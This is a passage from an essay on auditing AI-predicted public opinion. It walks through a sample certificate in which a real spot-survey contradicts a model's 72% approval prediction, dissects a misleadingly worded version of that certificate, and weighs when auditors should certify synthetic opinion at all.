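| **Statement** | "An AI assistant should name its sources whenever it gives medical advice." Options: agree, disagree, pass. Only "agree" counts as approval. |
| **Scope** | The approval rate among the 1,000 volunteers, as predicted by the operator |
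| **Model** | Model A, version of 2 June 2026, with the prompt and settings in the public deposit of 10 June. The operator chose this statement from 40 drafts for its high predicted approval. |
| **Sampling list** | All 1,000 volunteers registered on 1 June 2026. The auditor drew 400 using a public lottery number published on 11 June. |
| **Survey** | 12–19 June 2026. 236 agreed, 144 disagreed or passed, 20 did not reply. |
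| **Assumptions** | People answered as they would have on the consultation platform. The range covers every possible answer by the 20 who did not reply. |
| **Other results** | The predicted rate was off by 8 points on average for 200 existing statements with all votes hidden, and by 24 at most. Separate predictions for age groups agreed with the total to within 1 point, but a model that predicted 72% for everyone would also pass this test. |
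| **Decision** | The operator's rule requires approval by more than half. The majority stands for any overestimate below 22 points. |
| **Exclusions** | The rest of the country, individual volunteers, subgroups, other statements, and opinion at other times |
| **Responsibility** | The operator made the predictions and paid for this audit. The auditor chose the sample and is responsible for the conclusion. |
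| **Date and expiry** | Issued 30 June 2026. Expires 30 September 2026, or at once if the wording, response options or list of volunteers changes. |

The auditor calculates the range by counting the 20 missing people first as opponents, which gives 59% support in the sample, and then as supporters, which gives 64%. The auditor then widens the range at both ends to allow for sampling error. If many more answers had been missing, the auditor could not have certified a majority without assuming something about the people who didn't reply.

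The conclusion comes first and makes sense without the rest of the table, because many people will read only that. It gives the result from people's answers before the prediction. In the certificate, the auditor supports the operator's decision but rejects its number, and an operator that published only the words "independently certified" would hide that.

The three-month expiry is a judgment call. The survey will always be evidence of what these volunteers thought in June, but it will become less useful as a guide to current opinion. The finding about the prediction applies only to the version of the model named in the certificate, so the operator can't use it to advertise a later version.

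### The same audit, reported badly

Another auditor could use the same evidence to write a certificate that sounds more impressive. The left column contains its full text.

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "OPINION VERIFIED" (a seal) | No report accompanies it. The IAASB allow accountants to use a symbol only if a written report is readily available with it. |
| "An independent audit, performed by reference to international assurance standards," | The auditor either followed a standard or didn't. The IAASB warn that such vague wording may mislead. |
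| "confirms that 72%" | This is the prediction that the spot-survey contradicted. |
| "of the public" | The auditor sampled only the operator's volunteers. |
| "approve the new rule," | Most of them have never been asked, and those who were rated a statement, which may differ from the final rule. |
| "according to a survey of 1,000 people" | The survey reached 380 people. The 1,000 answers came from a model, so AAPOR would not allow the word "survey" for them. |
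| "with a margin of error of 2.8 points." | The polling formula treats the 1,000 predictions as if they were real answers. |
| "The model is 86% accurate" | The figure comes from individual votes hidden at random, which says little about the approval rate of a new statement. |
| "and passed every consistency test." | A model that predicted 72% for everyone would pass too. |
| No date, model version, exclusions or expiry | Readers can't tell what the auditor checked or whether it still applies. |

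Several of these phrases have some basis in fact. The audit was independent, and the model got 86% of the hidden votes right and passed the tests. The phrases still mislead because readers will take them as evidence for the 72%.

### Whether to certify at all

Even an honest certificate may do harm. A minister can cite it at a press conference, and a newspaper can shorten it to "auditors back AI poll". *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) reports a related concern from Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University. She fears that if political elites learn what the public thinks from AI and then reflect it back to the public, the resulting shared reality will be artificial at its core. A certificate could speed this up by making a predicted opinion look like an established fact. People may then adopt the opinion because they believe that most others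 hold it.

Qualifications in the small print don't answer this objection. Better rules for the certificate, such as banning seals and putting the human result in the first line, help somewhat. Before issuing the certificate, the auditor can also show it to a few hundred people and ask them what share of the public approves of the rule. If many reply "72%", the certificate has failed, even if every sentence in it is true.

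The objection applies most to audits that collected no answers to the new statement. An auditor who has checked only the process and the consistency of the predictions can describe those checks accurately, but calling the report a certificate will suggest that somebody has also checked the 72% approval rate. The auditor should publish such results as a list of findings, with a disclaimer of opinion on that rate.

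Others refuse to deal with synthetic opinion at all. In *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*, the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne says it will not include synthetic data in its averages or election forecasts, and that it doesn't regard results as a poll unless the source interviews real people. This is a sensible policy for an organisation that averages polls, since it can do its job without synthetic data.

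An auditor's refusal has different consequences, because the operator may go on using the predictions. In the example, nobody would have discovered that the 72% was too high. Operators with careful methods would also have no way to distinguish themselves from those without. But an auditor can examine a prediction and still refuse to certify it. An adverse opinion or a disclaimer gives the public more information than silence, as long as the auditor can publish it. ISAE 3400 also permits the auditor to withdraw quietly, which gives the public no more information than silence.

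The amount of evidence required should depend on how the operator will use the prediction. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, told Karpas about rules his team wrote for political parties that simulate focus groups. Under these rules, parties should not use simulation to understand how voters make sense of politics. Whether they can use it to choose a message or a position depends on how risky the decision is and how closely the simulation resembles real people. Internal brainstorming carries little risk, but a party should not use simulation to decide on an alliance.

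The same reasoning suggests that an operator who uses predictions only to choose which drafts to put to a vote needs disclosure but no certificate. An operator who wants to adopt a rule because "the volunteers approve" should have to show answers from a random sample of the volunteers. An operator who has published 200 predictions can instead have the auditor certify an error rate for the whole list.

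Both policies fail if the operator can choose which reports the public sees. An operator who dislikes the finding that 72% is too high could withhold it and hire a more accommodating auditor. Before the auditor draws the sample, the operator should therefore have to sign a contract that requires the auditor's report to be published whatever it concludes.
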